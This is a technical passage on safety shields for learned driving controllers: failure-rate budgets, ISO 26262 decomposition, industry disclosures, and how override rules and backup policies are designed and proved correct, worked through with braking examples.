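A safety driver on board also changes the calculation. HSE typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the correct action one time in ten, and at best one time in 100. If the shuttle's driver failed one time in ten, independently of the shield, the shield could miss 9 in 100,000 demands. If the company removed the driver, the same shield would have to meet a requirement ten times stricter. One in ten may be optimistic for the driver, who would have only a second or two to react, because HSE's figure is for operators responding to alarms in a plant.

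### What retraining does to the budget

Now the developer retrains the controller. The new version keeps shorter gaps in traffic to make better progress, and demands on the shield become ten times as frequent. The shield is unchanged and still misses 9 in a million demands.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Demands per hour | 1 in 100 hours (10⁻²) | 1 in 10 hours (10⁻¹) |
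| Share of demands missed | 9 in a million | 9 in a million |
| Harm from missed demands, per hour | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Harm from shield hardware faults, per hour | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Total, per hour | 10⁻⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

The total is now about nine times the tolerable rate. In the fleet of 1,000 shuttles, which together run 3.65 million hours a year, the expected number of harmful events rises from one in almost three years to more than three a year. To meet the tolerable rate again, the developer would have to improve the shield until it missed no more than 9 in 10 million demands, or return to a controller that creates fewer demands.

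An operator who counts overrides would notice the change on the first day, long before anyone was hurt, because this fleet produces about 100 demands a day before retraining and 1,000 a day afterwards. The count only approximates the number of demands, since it includes needless activations and leaves out missed ones, but a tenfold rise would be hard to overlook. A developer should therefore specify a maximum demand rate for the learned controller and a maximum share of demands the shield may miss, and treat a breach of either as a safety defect.

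Retraining can also change the kind of demands the shield faces. Suppose a better controller handles most of the easy cases itself, so that demands fall to one in 1,000 hours, but the remaining demands are harder and the shield misses 50 in a million. The shield now misses its original target by a wide margin, yet the total rate of harm, including hardware faults, is only 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the budget. A more worrying possibility is that retraining makes demands both more frequent and harder. The share of demands that the shield misses with one version of the controller applies to the next version only if the demands are of the same kind.

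The calculation also assumes that the shield is no more likely to fail when the controller does. Suppose both use the same camera, and low sun blinding it causes one demand in 1,000. The shield misses every one of these demands, so it misses at least 1,000 in a million, more than 100 times the allowance, however good it is otherwise. Part 5 of the IEC standard includes a diagram of such common causes between control system and safety system. With so small an allowance, making the shield independent of the controller matters more than almost any improvement to the shield's software.

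### Decomposition under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 divides the requirement differently. Engineers assign each hazardous event an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) based on how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the event could cause them, and how well the people involved could avoid them. They would normally assign ASIL D, the highest level, to a shuttle driving through a pedestrian crossing without braking, because the injuries could be fatal, crossings are common, and nobody on board can brake.

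The standard then permits decomposition, in which two independent parts each take on a requirement that fulfils the original one, and at least one of them may have a lower level. For ASIL D, the permitted pairs are C with A, B with B, and D with QM. QM stands for quality management, the reviews, version control and testing that a competent manufacturer applies to any product. In the last pair, the shield must meet the full ASIL D requirement, and the developer builds the learned controller under QM. The labels D(D) and QM(D) record the original level in brackets as a reminder of the hazard each part helps to control.

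Assigning D to the shield and QM to the learned controller is attractive because even the lower automotive levels expect detailed software requirements that a reviewer can check against the design, and a trained network contains nothing comparable. But the shield then has to meet the original safety requirement on its own, and the controller's good driving adds practically nothing to the safety argument.

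Independence requires that no single cause, such as a failed power supply or a misleading sensor reading, can defeat both the controller and the shield. It also requires that a failure in the controller cannot spread to the shield. This could happen if the network overloaded a processor they share and delayed the shield's calculation. If the developer cannot show independence, the decomposition is invalid and the learned controller has to meet ASIL D as well. IEC 61508 has a similar rule for safety-related systems that serve the same overall safety function. According to Fowler, if nobody can show that these systems are independent, all of them take the highest integrity level among them.

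An ASIL does not replace the budget of 9 in a million, because its "exposure" rating measures how often the vehicle meets a pedestrian crossing, not how often the controller ignores one. The level therefore stays at D even if retraining makes demands on the shield ten times as frequent. For random hardware faults at ASIL D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour, which matches the amount reserved in the worked example. Decomposition does not relax this target. For misses that involve no fault, such as when working sensors fail to pick out a pedestrian in the rain, the developer has to set a numerical target under ISO 21448. That standard also applies to the learned controller, whatever ASIL the decomposition gives it.

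### What Waymo and NVIDIA disclose

Companies that put learned driving software on the road describe arrangements of this kind but do not give the figures that such a budget needs. NVIDIA writes that its DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA uses an end-to-end AI system for core driving and a parallel "classical safety stack" for redundancy and guardrails. For robotaxis, a June 2026 NVIDIA post describes a layer of deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking, which carmakers can combine with learned models such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also pairs Alpamayo with "independent safety checks".

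The June post claims ASIL D for Halos Core, the underlying operating system, but gives no integrity level for the guardrails. NVIDIA (2025) earlier reported that the testing company TÜV SÜD had certified DriveOS 6.0, from the previous generation of that operating system, to ASIL D. Such a certificate is valuable because a shield needs a computer that runs its calculations on time and keeps other programs from interfering. It is not evidence that the shield's rules recognise enough dangerous situations.

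Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a generative model that proposes trajectories and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that this layer is itself "AI-based", checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop". Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that the layer is needed because even the best AI models still hallucinate and a car has no button to reload the page.

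Neither of Waymo's posts gives the validation layer's integrity level, the rate at which it rejects trajectories, or the share of dangerous ones it lets through. The posts also do not establish how independent the layer is of Waymo's foundation model. According to the 2025 post, that model generates the trajectories and also produces signals for validating them. If the layer relies heavily on those signals, a pedestrian the model overlooks could be missing from both the plan and the check. Waymo may have other safeguards against this, but it does not describe them.

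Waymo does publish results for the vehicle as a whole, and in the 2025 post it reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have. This is better evidence of present safety than any integrity level, but it measures the product of all four factors, so a good controller with a weak shield can produce the same result as a poor controller with a strong one. The difference matters when Waymo retrains the controller or moves to a new city, because a weak shield would then offer little protection against a mistake.

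Commercial secrecy probably explains some of the gaps. NVIDIA, for example, provides an application note on the safety use of its robotics computers only under a non-disclosure agreement, so customers see more than the public does. An authority, or an assessor working for a customer, can demand the missing figures as a condition of approval or purchase. An injured person's lawyer usually has to wait for a court to order the figures released.

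### When the shield becomes as complex as the controller

Shields are meant to be easier to verify than the controller, but Waymo's "AI-based" validation layer supports the objection that they may not be. To judge a trajectory in city traffic, a shield has to detect pedestrians, estimate their speed and predict where they may go, and engineers adopted learning to handle these same tasks. If the shield also needs a neural network for them, the developer has two components that nobody can fully verify and may need a third to monitor the shield.

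Rueß and Burton distinguish safety problems that come from the difficulty of the task from those that come from the particular learning technique. A busy street is unpredictable for any machine, so a shield operating there faces the first kind of problem however its developers build it. It can avoid much of the second kind because its task is narrower. The shield only has to determine whether the vehicle could still stop safely after the controller's proposed action, while the controller has to choose a good action among many.

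For this narrower question, engineers can often make a shield more cautious instead of giving it more knowledge. A shield need not distinguish a child from a litter bin if it treats every solid object of that size as something that might move into the road, but it will then intervene more often. Hess and colleagues describe the same trade-off in terms of the safe set, where enforcing a smaller set makes the shield take control from the learned controller more often. A developer can thus keep a shield simple by accepting a slower, more hesitant vehicle, up to the point where needless braking becomes a hazard.

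The shield can also stay the same when the developer retrains the controller. Even a laborious proof then does not have to be repeated, as long as the demand rate stays within its limit and the proof still covers the kinds of demand that occur. Hess and colleagues also expect that a single proof could cover whole classes of similar scenarios, but they leave open how much effort this would save compared with established procedures.

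The reply is convincing for the part of the shield that decides, because a braking calculation is simpler than a driving policy. It is much weaker for the part that detects. A cautious rule cannot brake for a pedestrian who is missing from its data, and if a neural network supplies those data, the pedestrians it misses count against the allowance of 9 misses in a million. Such a shield is rule-based only after detection. The developer should give the detector a separate share of that allowance and show that the detector stays within it, preferably using a sensor that the learned controller does not depend on.

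## Choosing the override rule and proving that it works

Once the sensors have located an obstacle, the shield's override rule determines which of the learned controller's proposals reach the brakes and what replaces the others. Engineers mostly use one of four kinds of rule: a table of permitted actions, a switch at the edge of the safe set, a barrier function that alters the action slightly, or a search for a path to a safe stop.

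Hess and colleagues use invariance to prove that an override rule works. A system that starts in the safe set and follows the backup policy must stay in the set, whichever of the expected disturbances occur. The rule is sound if it also prevents the learned controller from taking the system out of the set.

The braking example shows how the rules differ. The car is again travelling at 6 m/s, 8 m from an obstacle, and can brake at no more than 5 m/s². Its learned controller keeps proposing zero acceleration.

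### Discrete shields

A discrete shield is a table that lists the permitted actions for every state of a finite model. Engineers write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what may happen and in what order. Besides "never hit an obstacle", temporal logic can express rules that depend on the past, such as "after a collision, stay stationary until a person at the scene has confirmed that nobody is under the vehicle". Software turns the requirement into an automaton, a state machine that records the relevant history, and combines it with the model. Every violation then corresponds to reaching an unsafe state of the combined model.

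Könighofer and colleagues describe the next step as solving a game against the surroundings. An algorithm works backwards from the unsafe states. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the controller does, the surroundings can respond in a way that leads to an unsafe or dangerous state, and it repeats this until it finds no more. The remaining states form the "winning region", and the shield permits an action only if every possible outcome lies inside it.

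The car example uses time steps of 0.4 s, distances in cells of 0.4 m, and speeds of 0, 2, 4 and 6 m/s. Braking for one step reduces the speed by 2 m/s. From 6 m/s, the car travels 2.0 m in a step if it brakes and 2.4 m if it coasts. The first round of the algorithm marks the states in which even braking leads to a collision within one step, such as 6 m/s with less than 2 m left. The second round adds 6 m/s with 2.0, 2.4 or 2.8 m left, because braking from there leads to a state already marked. The third round adds 6 m/s with 3.2 m left, and the fourth adds none. At 6 m/s, the car is therefore in danger at any distance under 3.6 m, which agrees with the formula v²/(2a).

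At 8 m the shield lets the car coast, because coasting takes it to 5.6 m, which is still in the winning region. Another step of coasting would take it to 3.2 m, outside that region, so at 5.6 m the shield permits only braking. The car stops 0.4 m short of the obstacle. It starts to brake 2 m earlier than it physically needs to, because the shield decides only every 0.4 s. Finer steps and cells reduce this early braking but make the table larger.

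The algorithm is standard, so the engineers' main task is to prove that the finite model covers everything the real car can do. For example, they might always round the speed up and the distance down. Computing time grows only in proportion to the size of the model, and Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle billions of states. But each new variable multiplies the number of states, so five variables with 100 values each already give ten billion.

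An alternative is to analyse only the next few steps while the system runs. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* that one such method has no guaranteed upper limit on its computing time. It therefore suits only systems that can safely wait for an answer, unlike a moving car.

### Switching at the edge of the safe set

The switching rule works with continuous distances and speeds. It applies the learned controller's action while the state is inside the safe set and switches to the backup policy as soon as the state reaches the set's edge. Engineers want the largest possible safe set to keep interventions rare.

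Hamilton-Jacobi reachability analysis computes this set. It treats control and disturbance as opponents in a game over a safety margin g(x), which is negative in harmful states. The value of a state x is the smallest margin that will ever occur if both sides play as well as they can:

V(x) = max over control, min over disturbance, of the smallest g along the path.

The largest safe set contains every state with V(x) ≥ 0. For the car, g is the distance d to the obstacle, and there are no disturbances. The best control is full braking, which takes a distance of v²/(2a), so V = d − v²/(2a). At 6 m/s, with braking at a = 5 m/s², V reaches zero when d = 36/10 = 3.6 m. The car coasts for 4.4 m, then brakes for 1.2 seconds and stops exactly at the obstacle. A real design would add a margin, for example by counting the last metre before the obstacle as harmful too.

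In this example the proof is one line of algebra. In most others, software has to compute V numerically on a grid of states, and the engineers must show that numerical errors have not put unsafe states inside the set. The grid also grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six continuous variables. A car and one pedestrian have eight if each is described by two position coordinates, a speed and a direction. Once V has been computed, however, the shield only has to look it up in each cycle.

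The typical failure is chattering, in which the backup policy moves the state just inside the safe set, the learned controller drives it back to the edge, and the brakes switch on and off rapidly. Hess and colleagues note that designers therefore often keep the backup policy active for more than one cycle, which reduces chattering but leaves the learned controller in control less of the time.

### Control barrier functions

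A barrier rule starts to intervene before the system reaches the edge. It uses a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge, and limits how fast h may fall. The limit is −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. At the edge, h may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross it. In each cycle the shield solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ½‖u − u_L‖² subject to ∇h(x)·f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)), with u within the limits of the actuators.

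Here u_L is the action the learned controller proposes, u is the action the shield sends on, and f(x, u) is the rate at which the state changes. The resulting rate of change of h is ∇h·f. The shield chooses the permitted action closest to the proposed one.

For the car, Hess and colleagues use h = d − v²/(2a), the same quantity as V above, and α(h) = 2h. Let b be the applied braking. The distance shrinks at the rate v, and the stopping distance shrinks at v·b/a, so h changes at −v + v·b/a. The condition becomes

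−v + v·b/a ≥ −2h, or b ≥ a(1 − 2h/v).

At 8 m, h is 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 and the right-hand side is negative, so the car may coast. The right-hand side reaches zero when h = v/2 = 3, at a distance of 3.6 + 3 = 6.6 m. From there the shield brakes gently, then harder. Integrating the rule over time shows that braking peaks at about 4.0 m/s², when the car has slowed to about 2 m/s. The braking then eases, and the car creeps towards the obstacle without reaching it.

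The factor 2 in α is a design choice. For a factor k, braking starts at v²/(2a) + v/k. With k = 1 this distance is 9.6 m, so the shield would already be braking at the start of the example. With k = 10 it is 4.2 m, and the rule behaves almost like a switch.

The engineers have to prove that in every state of the set, some available action satisfies the condition. In the example, full braking always satisfies it, because the required braking, a(1 − 2h/v), cannot exceed a while h is at least zero. The proof can fail for a less careful choice of h, such as h = d − v × 1 s, which requires a gap of one second. A car at 6 m/s and 6 m from the obstacle is then on the edge of the set, where h = 0, and the condition requires braking at 6 m/s², which is more than the car can achieve. The optimisation has no solution, although the car could stop in 3.6 m.

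There is no general method for finding a valid h, and the functions that engineers construct by hand tend to be too cautious. Software can search for a polynomial h, but this usually requires the system's equations to be polynomials as well. Solving the optimisation while driving is much easier than finding h. If the control enters the equations linearly, the optimisation is a quadratic program, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

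A general-purpose solver may still fail to finish in time, and an error message does not necessarily mean that no safe action exists. *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha, 2026) addresses both problems for shields with a single safety condition and a separate limit on each actuator. Its method finds the exact solution in a bounded number of steps. Combined with verified arithmetic, the method distinguishes three results: a safe command, proof that none exists, and a case that rounding errors leave undecided. This distinction matters for a safety case because proof that no safe command exists points to a badly chosen barrier, while an undecided case points to the software.

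### Predictive filters

A predictive filter does not need a large safe set in advance. In each cycle it looks for a path from the current state to a small terminal safe set, such as "stationary in front of the obstacle". Over a horizon of T seconds, it solves

minimise ½‖u(0) − u_L‖², such that the path follows the model, avoids harmful states, respects the actuator limits and is in the terminal set at time T.

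The filter applies only the first action of the plan, then solves the problem again in the next cycle. If a safe path begins with the learned controller's proposed action, the filter passes that action unchanged. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) contrasts reachability analysis, which computes the safe set explicitly, with predictive filters, which define it implicitly as all the states from which a safe path exists.

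Hess and colleagues plan over a horizon of 1.5 s, divided into 30 steps of 0.05 s. Full braking at 5 m/s² reduces the speed by 0.25 m/s per step, so the car can stop within the horizon from at most 7.5 m/s. From 6 m/s it needs only 24 steps. While coasting at 6 m/s, the car travels 0.3 m per step, so after 14 steps it has 3.8 m left. Another step would leave 3.5 m, which is too short a distance to stop in, so the filter begins to brake.

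At 8 m/s, the car needs 32 steps to stop. The filter's plan ends before then, so it finds no path even if the obstacle is 100 m away. A longer horizon solves this but requires more computation in every cycle.

The engineers have to prove that the filter will always have a valid plan. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) calls this property recursive feasibility. If a valid plan exists now and the car carries out its first step, the remaining steps still lead into the terminal set. Some action keeps the system inside that set, so the filter can add one more step at the end to make a full plan again. For a stationary car, that step is to keep the brakes on. The argument fails if the car doesn't end up where the model predicted, so filters that allow for disturbances plan with a margin.

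With linear equations and constraints, the problem is again a quadratic program, but a larger one than the barrier rule's. With nonlinear equations, it can have several local solutions, and the solver may take too long or find none. In *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Lu and colleagues (2026) saw a conventional predictive filter fail in simulation when the controller's proposals became very noisy. On a cart that balances a pole, the solver reported that the problem had no solution. They attribute this to the short horizon, which let the system drift into states from which the filter could not recover it. But the filter also failed on a much simpler benchmark with an exact model, where a proper terminal set should have prevented failure whatever the controller proposed. So the terminal set probably deserves as much scrutiny as the horizon.

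### Which rule to choose

| Rule | Starts to brake | Hardest braking | Main computing effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete shield (0.4 s steps) | at 5.6 m, after 0.40 s | 5 m/s² | before driving |
| Switch at the edge | at 3.6 m, after 0.73 s | 5 m/s² | before driving |
| Barrier function (k = 2) | at 6.6 m, after 0.23 s | about 4 m/s² | before driving to find h, then a small problem per cycle |
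| Predictive filter (0.05 s steps) | at 3.8 m, after 0.70 s | 5 m/s² | in every cycle |

A switch suits a problem with few variables where abrupt braking is acceptable, such as stopping for an obstacle in a single lane. A barrier function is gentler on passengers, if engineers can find a valid one. In moving traffic, a predictive filter is often the most practical choice, because it is much easier to prove that a small set of stationary states is safe than to compute a large safe set that accounts for many road users. A discrete shield is the natural choice for rules about the order of events. Engineers can also combine these methods, for instance by using a discrete shield that determines whether the vehicle may move after a collision and a predictive filter that controls how it moves.

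The choice of override rule also affects what operators can learn from override counts on the road. A barrier function alters actions while the car could still coast safely for a while, so many of its overrides are not demands. An operator who monitors the demand rate by counting overrides will overestimate it, and cannot compare the count with one from a vehicle that uses a switch.

### When some risk has to be allowed

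An absolute guarantee covers everything the surroundings might do, however unlikely. If the model allows any pedestrian on the pavement to step into the road without warning, a car with an absolute shield can never drive past a pedestrian at normal speed. A probabilistic shield uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities. The shield permits an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next n steps is at most ε, assuming the controller acts as safely as it can afterwards. The number of steps has to be finite because even a very rare event becomes almost certain over unlimited time.

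In their 2025 article, Könighofer and colleagues tested this on a simulated delivery drone that had to fly between buildings, with a 5% chance in each cell that the wind would push it off course. The shields looked 20 steps ahead. With ε = 0, the drone learned to fly all the way round the building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly farther from the walls than an unshielded drone did. It also learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a shield that forbade all risk. Lower values of ε led to fewer crashes.

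But ε limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole trip. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this with an action that causes harm one time in ten, in a task where the total probability of harm over four steps must not exceed 0.1. The shield permits the risky action at the first step because the controller could avoid all further risk afterwards. It permits the action again at each later step for the same reason. A controller that takes it every time causes harm with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%.

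A vehicle that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If the learned controller could take the maximum permitted risk in every decision, keeping the probability of harm below 10⁻⁷ per hour would require a limit of about 3 × 10⁻¹² per decision, and nobody can estimate probabilities in traffic that precisely.

Ideally, a shield would make every controller safe and never interfere with one that is already safe. Shields with absolute guarantees do both. However, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that when the permitted probability of harm is strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can do both, however the override rule is refined.

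The proof needs only five states. Suppose a coin toss sends the system left or right, and on each side the controller can choose a harmless action or one that certainly causes harm. The permitted probability of harm is one half. A controller that takes the harmful action on only one side is within the limit, but one that takes it on both sides causes harm every time. When the controller chooses the harmful action on the left, the shield has no information about what the controller would have done on the right. If the shield blocks the action, it may be interfering with an acceptable controller. If it permits the harmful action on the left and also on the right, it fails to stop a controller that exceeds the limit.

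Developers therefore have to give up one of the two properties. Heck and colleagues define an "optimistic" shield, which never blocks an acceptable controller but can let risk exceed the limit, and a "pessimistic" shield, which keeps risk within the limit. In their tests, the pessimistic shield permitted no more than a shield that forbids all risk. Heck and colleagues also build shields from logs of earlier decisions, adding one permitted decision at a time and checking after each addition that the total risk stays within the limit.

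In a power-management test with a 1% limit on the probability of reaching a bad state, an unshielded controller that ignored safety had a probability of 47.9%. An older type of shield compares each action's risk with that of the safest action. Its original form permitted no risk, and a variant blocked nothing, leaving the probability at 47.9%. The absolute shield reduced the probability to zero and permitted 77.1% of the controller's actions, while the shield built from logs reached exactly 1.0% and permitted 79.2%. In a drone task with a 20% limit, the shield built from logs permitted 65.6% of actions, compared with 20.7% for the absolute shield. Heck and colleagues also show that a shield can safely learn from new data only between runs. If it adds decisions during a run, it can become unsafe even though each version of it is safe on its own.

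All of this assumes known probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces each probability with a range and requires safety for the worst values in that range. If the ranges are estimated from samples, the guarantee holds with high confidence instead of certainty. The paper also proves that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This seems to contradict the result by Heck and colleagues, so the two must define shields or admissible policies differently. An assessor should find out how before relying on the stronger claim. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probabilities during training and recomputes the shield from them. This raises the question of how much risk to accept while the estimates are still poor.

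The safety case should include every number in a guarantee of this kind. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) compute sets in which a suitable policy can keep the system for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, and give a confidence η that the computed set has this property. If N is 100 steps of 0.1 s, for example, the guarantee covers ten seconds. The proof requires independently collected data for each stage of the calculation. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that, without a further proof, reusing the same data to search for the set and update the shield during operation is only a practical method motivated by the theory.

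### When a shield costs no performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a shield can make a controller safer without making it slower or less efficient, although developers often assume a trade-off. They compare two ways to obtain a safe controller with reinforcement learning. The ideal way is to search directly for the best controller among all those that never cause harm, but no practical algorithm can do this. The other is to pass every proposed action through the shield during training and keep using the same shield once the controller is in operation. As training approaches the optimum, both methods lead to the same long-run reward.

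The reasoning is short. A perfect shield passes every safe action unchanged, so the best safe controller remains available during training. And whatever a controller proposes, the shield turns it into safe behaviour, so no shielded controller can do better than the best safe one. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The shield is perfect: it changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest safe set.
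- Every training run starts inside that set.
- The surroundings, the rewards and the shield do not change over time.
- The rewards are bounded.

Oh and colleagues trained a small robot car in simulation to reach a goal among pillars and to circle quickly inside a square of walls. One version of the shield simulated the backup policy before accepting an action. With this version, the car never hit anything across five training runs per task, and its final reward was at least as high as without a shield. The reward was clearly higher on the circling task, perhaps because the car did not waste training time on crashes.

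The first assumption is the hardest to meet on the road. A barrier function violates it by design. In the braking example, the barrier function forbids coasting between 6.6 m and 3.6 m, where coasting is still safe. Any other shield that uses less than the largest safe set can also reduce performance. The third assumption is doubtful because traffic changes from year to year. The theorem compares the result only with the best safe controller, so a vehicle that used to drive dangerously fast will still become slower.

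Training with the shield switched on can also use up more of the safety budget. A dangerous proposal earns exactly the same reward as the safe action that replaces it, so training does not discourage dangerous proposals. This can raise the demand rate, and if the shield misses a few demands in a million, the rate of harm rises with it. Könighofer and colleagues mention that a shield can also subtract reward for risky actions. Developers who train with the shield on should probably include this penalty, and should measure the finished controller's demand rate in any case.

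### Learned filters and their certificates

Exact reachability analysis works only up to about six variables, so researchers train neural networks to approximate the value function V. Feng (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, does this for problems with up to 80 dimensions, and the resulting filter, running in real time, kept a radio-controlled car from colliding. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, trained one network for a range of tyre grip and track shapes, whereas an ordinary reachability calculation covers only the conditions it was made for. In tests on 11 track shapes not used in training, it kept the vehicle within bounds at every grip level tested. They also used it on a full-scale vehicle driving near its limits.

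These are test results, and a network that approximates V well can still be wrong near the edge of the safe set, where the shield depends on it most. Oh and colleagues found, for example, that a shield relying on the learned value function alone reduced the number of crashes but did not prevent them all. The version with no crashes used the same learned backup policy, but accepted an action only if a simulation showed the car coming to a stop afterwards. Its guarantee came from that check and the fact that a stationary car is safe, not from the accuracy of the network.

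A developer who wants to rely on the network itself has to verify it. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes an existing method that trains the network, searches for counterexamples, adds them to the training data and repeats until formal verification succeeds, which can take many rounds. The resulting certificate covers only that fixed network, so any later retraining of the filter invalidates it.

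Yin and colleagues make verification easier by restricting the filter to a quadratic program, whose coefficients they choose with reinforcement learning, instead of training an unrestricted network. After training, they check whether any combination of a state in the safe set and a proposal from the controller could lead to a next state outside the set. Answering this exactly is hard, but software can compute a lower bound on the remaining margin. If the bound is not negative, the filter is safe. If it is negative, the filter may still be safe, but the bound does not prove it.

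In the reported simulations, the filter had no violations and needed about 60,000 arithmetic operations per step on the cart-pole task, compared with 2.2 million for the conventional predictive filter. The certificate, however, applies only to systems with linear equations, and checking it requires those equations, even though training did not. It also assumes that the filter solves the quadratic program completely. The fast version stops after a fixed number of rounds, such as ten, so a developer who certifies the full version and installs the fast one has no proof for the filter in the vehicle.

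### What every proof is relative to

Each proof shows that the system never reaches a harmful state if it starts in the safe set and the proof's assumptions hold. An assessor should ask for the assumptions in writing, with the evidence for each.

The first step is to specify a model. In the braking example, the model consists of two equations of motion and a braking limit of 5 m/s², and it assumes exact measurements. If the sensors, reaction time or road surface differ from what the model assumes, the proof no longer applies to the car.

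The disturbance bounds state how much the world may deviate from the model. Suppose a downhill slope can reduce the car's braking by up to 0.5 m/s². The safe set must then be calculated with 4.5 m/s², and the switch acts at 36/9 = 4.0 m instead of 3.6 m. With a wider bound, the proof covers more situations, but the shield intervenes earlier. According to Hess and colleagues, developers can treat disturbances beyond the bound as outside the operational design domain or show that they are sufficiently improbable. If a disturbance exceeded its bound in one demand out of 100,000 and each such case ended in harm, this alone would cause 10 misses in a million, more than the 9 permitted by the earlier budget.

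The list of harmful states comes from the hazard analysis, and no calculation can add any that the analysis missed. The example's list leaves out rear-end collisions. Covering them would require adding the following vehicle's distance and speed to the state, and two more variables can make reachability analysis infeasible.

All four proofs assume that the car starts inside the safe set, a condition that is easy to overlook. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 3 m in front of the car, the car is immediately outside the safe set, because it needs 3.6 m to stop, and none of the proofs applies. The shield should still brake, since a slower collision does less harm, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining such a fallback in advance. Braking at 5 m/s², the car would hit the pedestrian at about 2.4 m/s instead of 6 m/s. To prevent the collision, the engineers would have to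 assume that a person might emerge from any place where someone could be hidden, and have the car pass parked vans slowly enough to stop in time. For a distance of 3 m, that means at most 5.5 m/s, or just under 20 km/h.

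## Building the backup policy

Every override rule for the braking car relied on full braking being available as soon as the rule triggered it. In a real vehicle, engineers have to build the backup policy's response, whether that is braking or something else, and show that it still works when other parts of the vehicle have failed.

### What a backup policy must satisfy

*Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) defines a backup policy by two properties. First, once the system is in a small terminal set of harmless states, such as standing still with the brakes applied, the policy keeps it there. Second, the policy brings the system into that set from any state in a surrounding region, within a fixed time and without passing through a harmful state. The states in that region are *recoverable*. With full braking as its backup, a car at 6 m/s is recoverable 3.8 m from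 an obstacle but not at 3.2 m.

This definition applies to a mathematical model in which the brakes always respond. In a real vehicle, the backup policy must work from every state in which the switch can hand over to it, with whatever sensors, power and actuators remain, until the vehicle reaches its specified safe state. The shuttle that has lost a forward camera has 60 seconds to reach the kerb, plus 6 seconds to stop in its lane if it finds no space. Without that camera, its backup policy needs a computer, steering, brakes and side sensors for 66 seconds. If the same fault can cut the main power supply, a reserve battery has to run all of them for that long. If the battery lasts only 20 seconds, the shuttle can rely on stopping in its lane but not on reaching the kerb.

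Staying in the terminal set can be as hard as reaching it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) therefore splits the backup policy into a recovery policy, which brings a robot to a resting point, and an equilibrium policy, which keeps it there. For a car on level ground, the equilibrium policy needs to do little more than apply the parking brake, while a walking robot needs constant small corrections to stay upright. For an aeroplane in flight, Hobbs and colleagues suggest safe loiter circles as the terminal set, though the aeroplane can stay in them only until its fuel runs out.

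### Simulating the backup first

Computing every recoverable state in advance is impractical for systems with many variables. Three filters instead simulate the backup policy while the system is running, starting only from the system's current state or one it is about to enter.

Model predictive shielding, Bastani's method, is the simplest. In each cycle, the filter:

1. simulates the learned controller's proposed action for one cycle;
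2. simulates the backup policy from the resulting state, for up to N cycles;
3. accepts the proposal if the simulated system reaches the terminal set without harm, and otherwise applies the backup policy.

The monitor in the first braking example worked this way, but with a formula instead of the simulation. As with a predictive filter, each recoverable state leads to another, because either the filter has just checked the next state or the backup policy is following a path the filter checked earlier. If a check takes too long, the filter can treat the check as failed and apply the backup policy, which is still safe.

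Bastani tested the method on a simulated cart that had to move right while balancing a pole. The learned controller had trained on runs of 200 time steps. In runs of 1,000 steps, almost none of the states it visited were safe without the shield, but all were safe with it. A shield without the recovery policy was equally safe, but the cart hardly moved because it could not leave the area around a resting point. A better backup policy therefore gives the learned controller more freedom.

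Backup control barrier functions alter the proposed action instead of replacing it. Chen, Jankovic and colleagues (2021), in *Backup Control Barrier Functions*, set out the steps:

1. Simulate the backup policy from the current state for T seconds.
2. Record the safety margin at points along the simulated path, and how far inside the terminal set the path ends.
3. Calculate how the action taken now would change each of these margins.
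4. Apply the action closest to the proposal for which no margin shrinks faster than the barrier rule allows.

For the car with full braking as its backup, the smallest margin along the path is d − v²/(2a), which is the function h from the earlier barrier rule. The method thus gives engineers a valid barrier function whenever they have a backup policy. The optimisation always has a solution inside the safe set, because applying the backup policy keeps the system on the simulated path, with the same margins.

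A longer simulation enlarges the safe set, as a longer horizon does for the predictive filter. In normal operation this filter uses the backup policy only to determine the limits and never hands control to it. The developer still needs a way to apply the backup policy if the computer that solves the optimisation fails.

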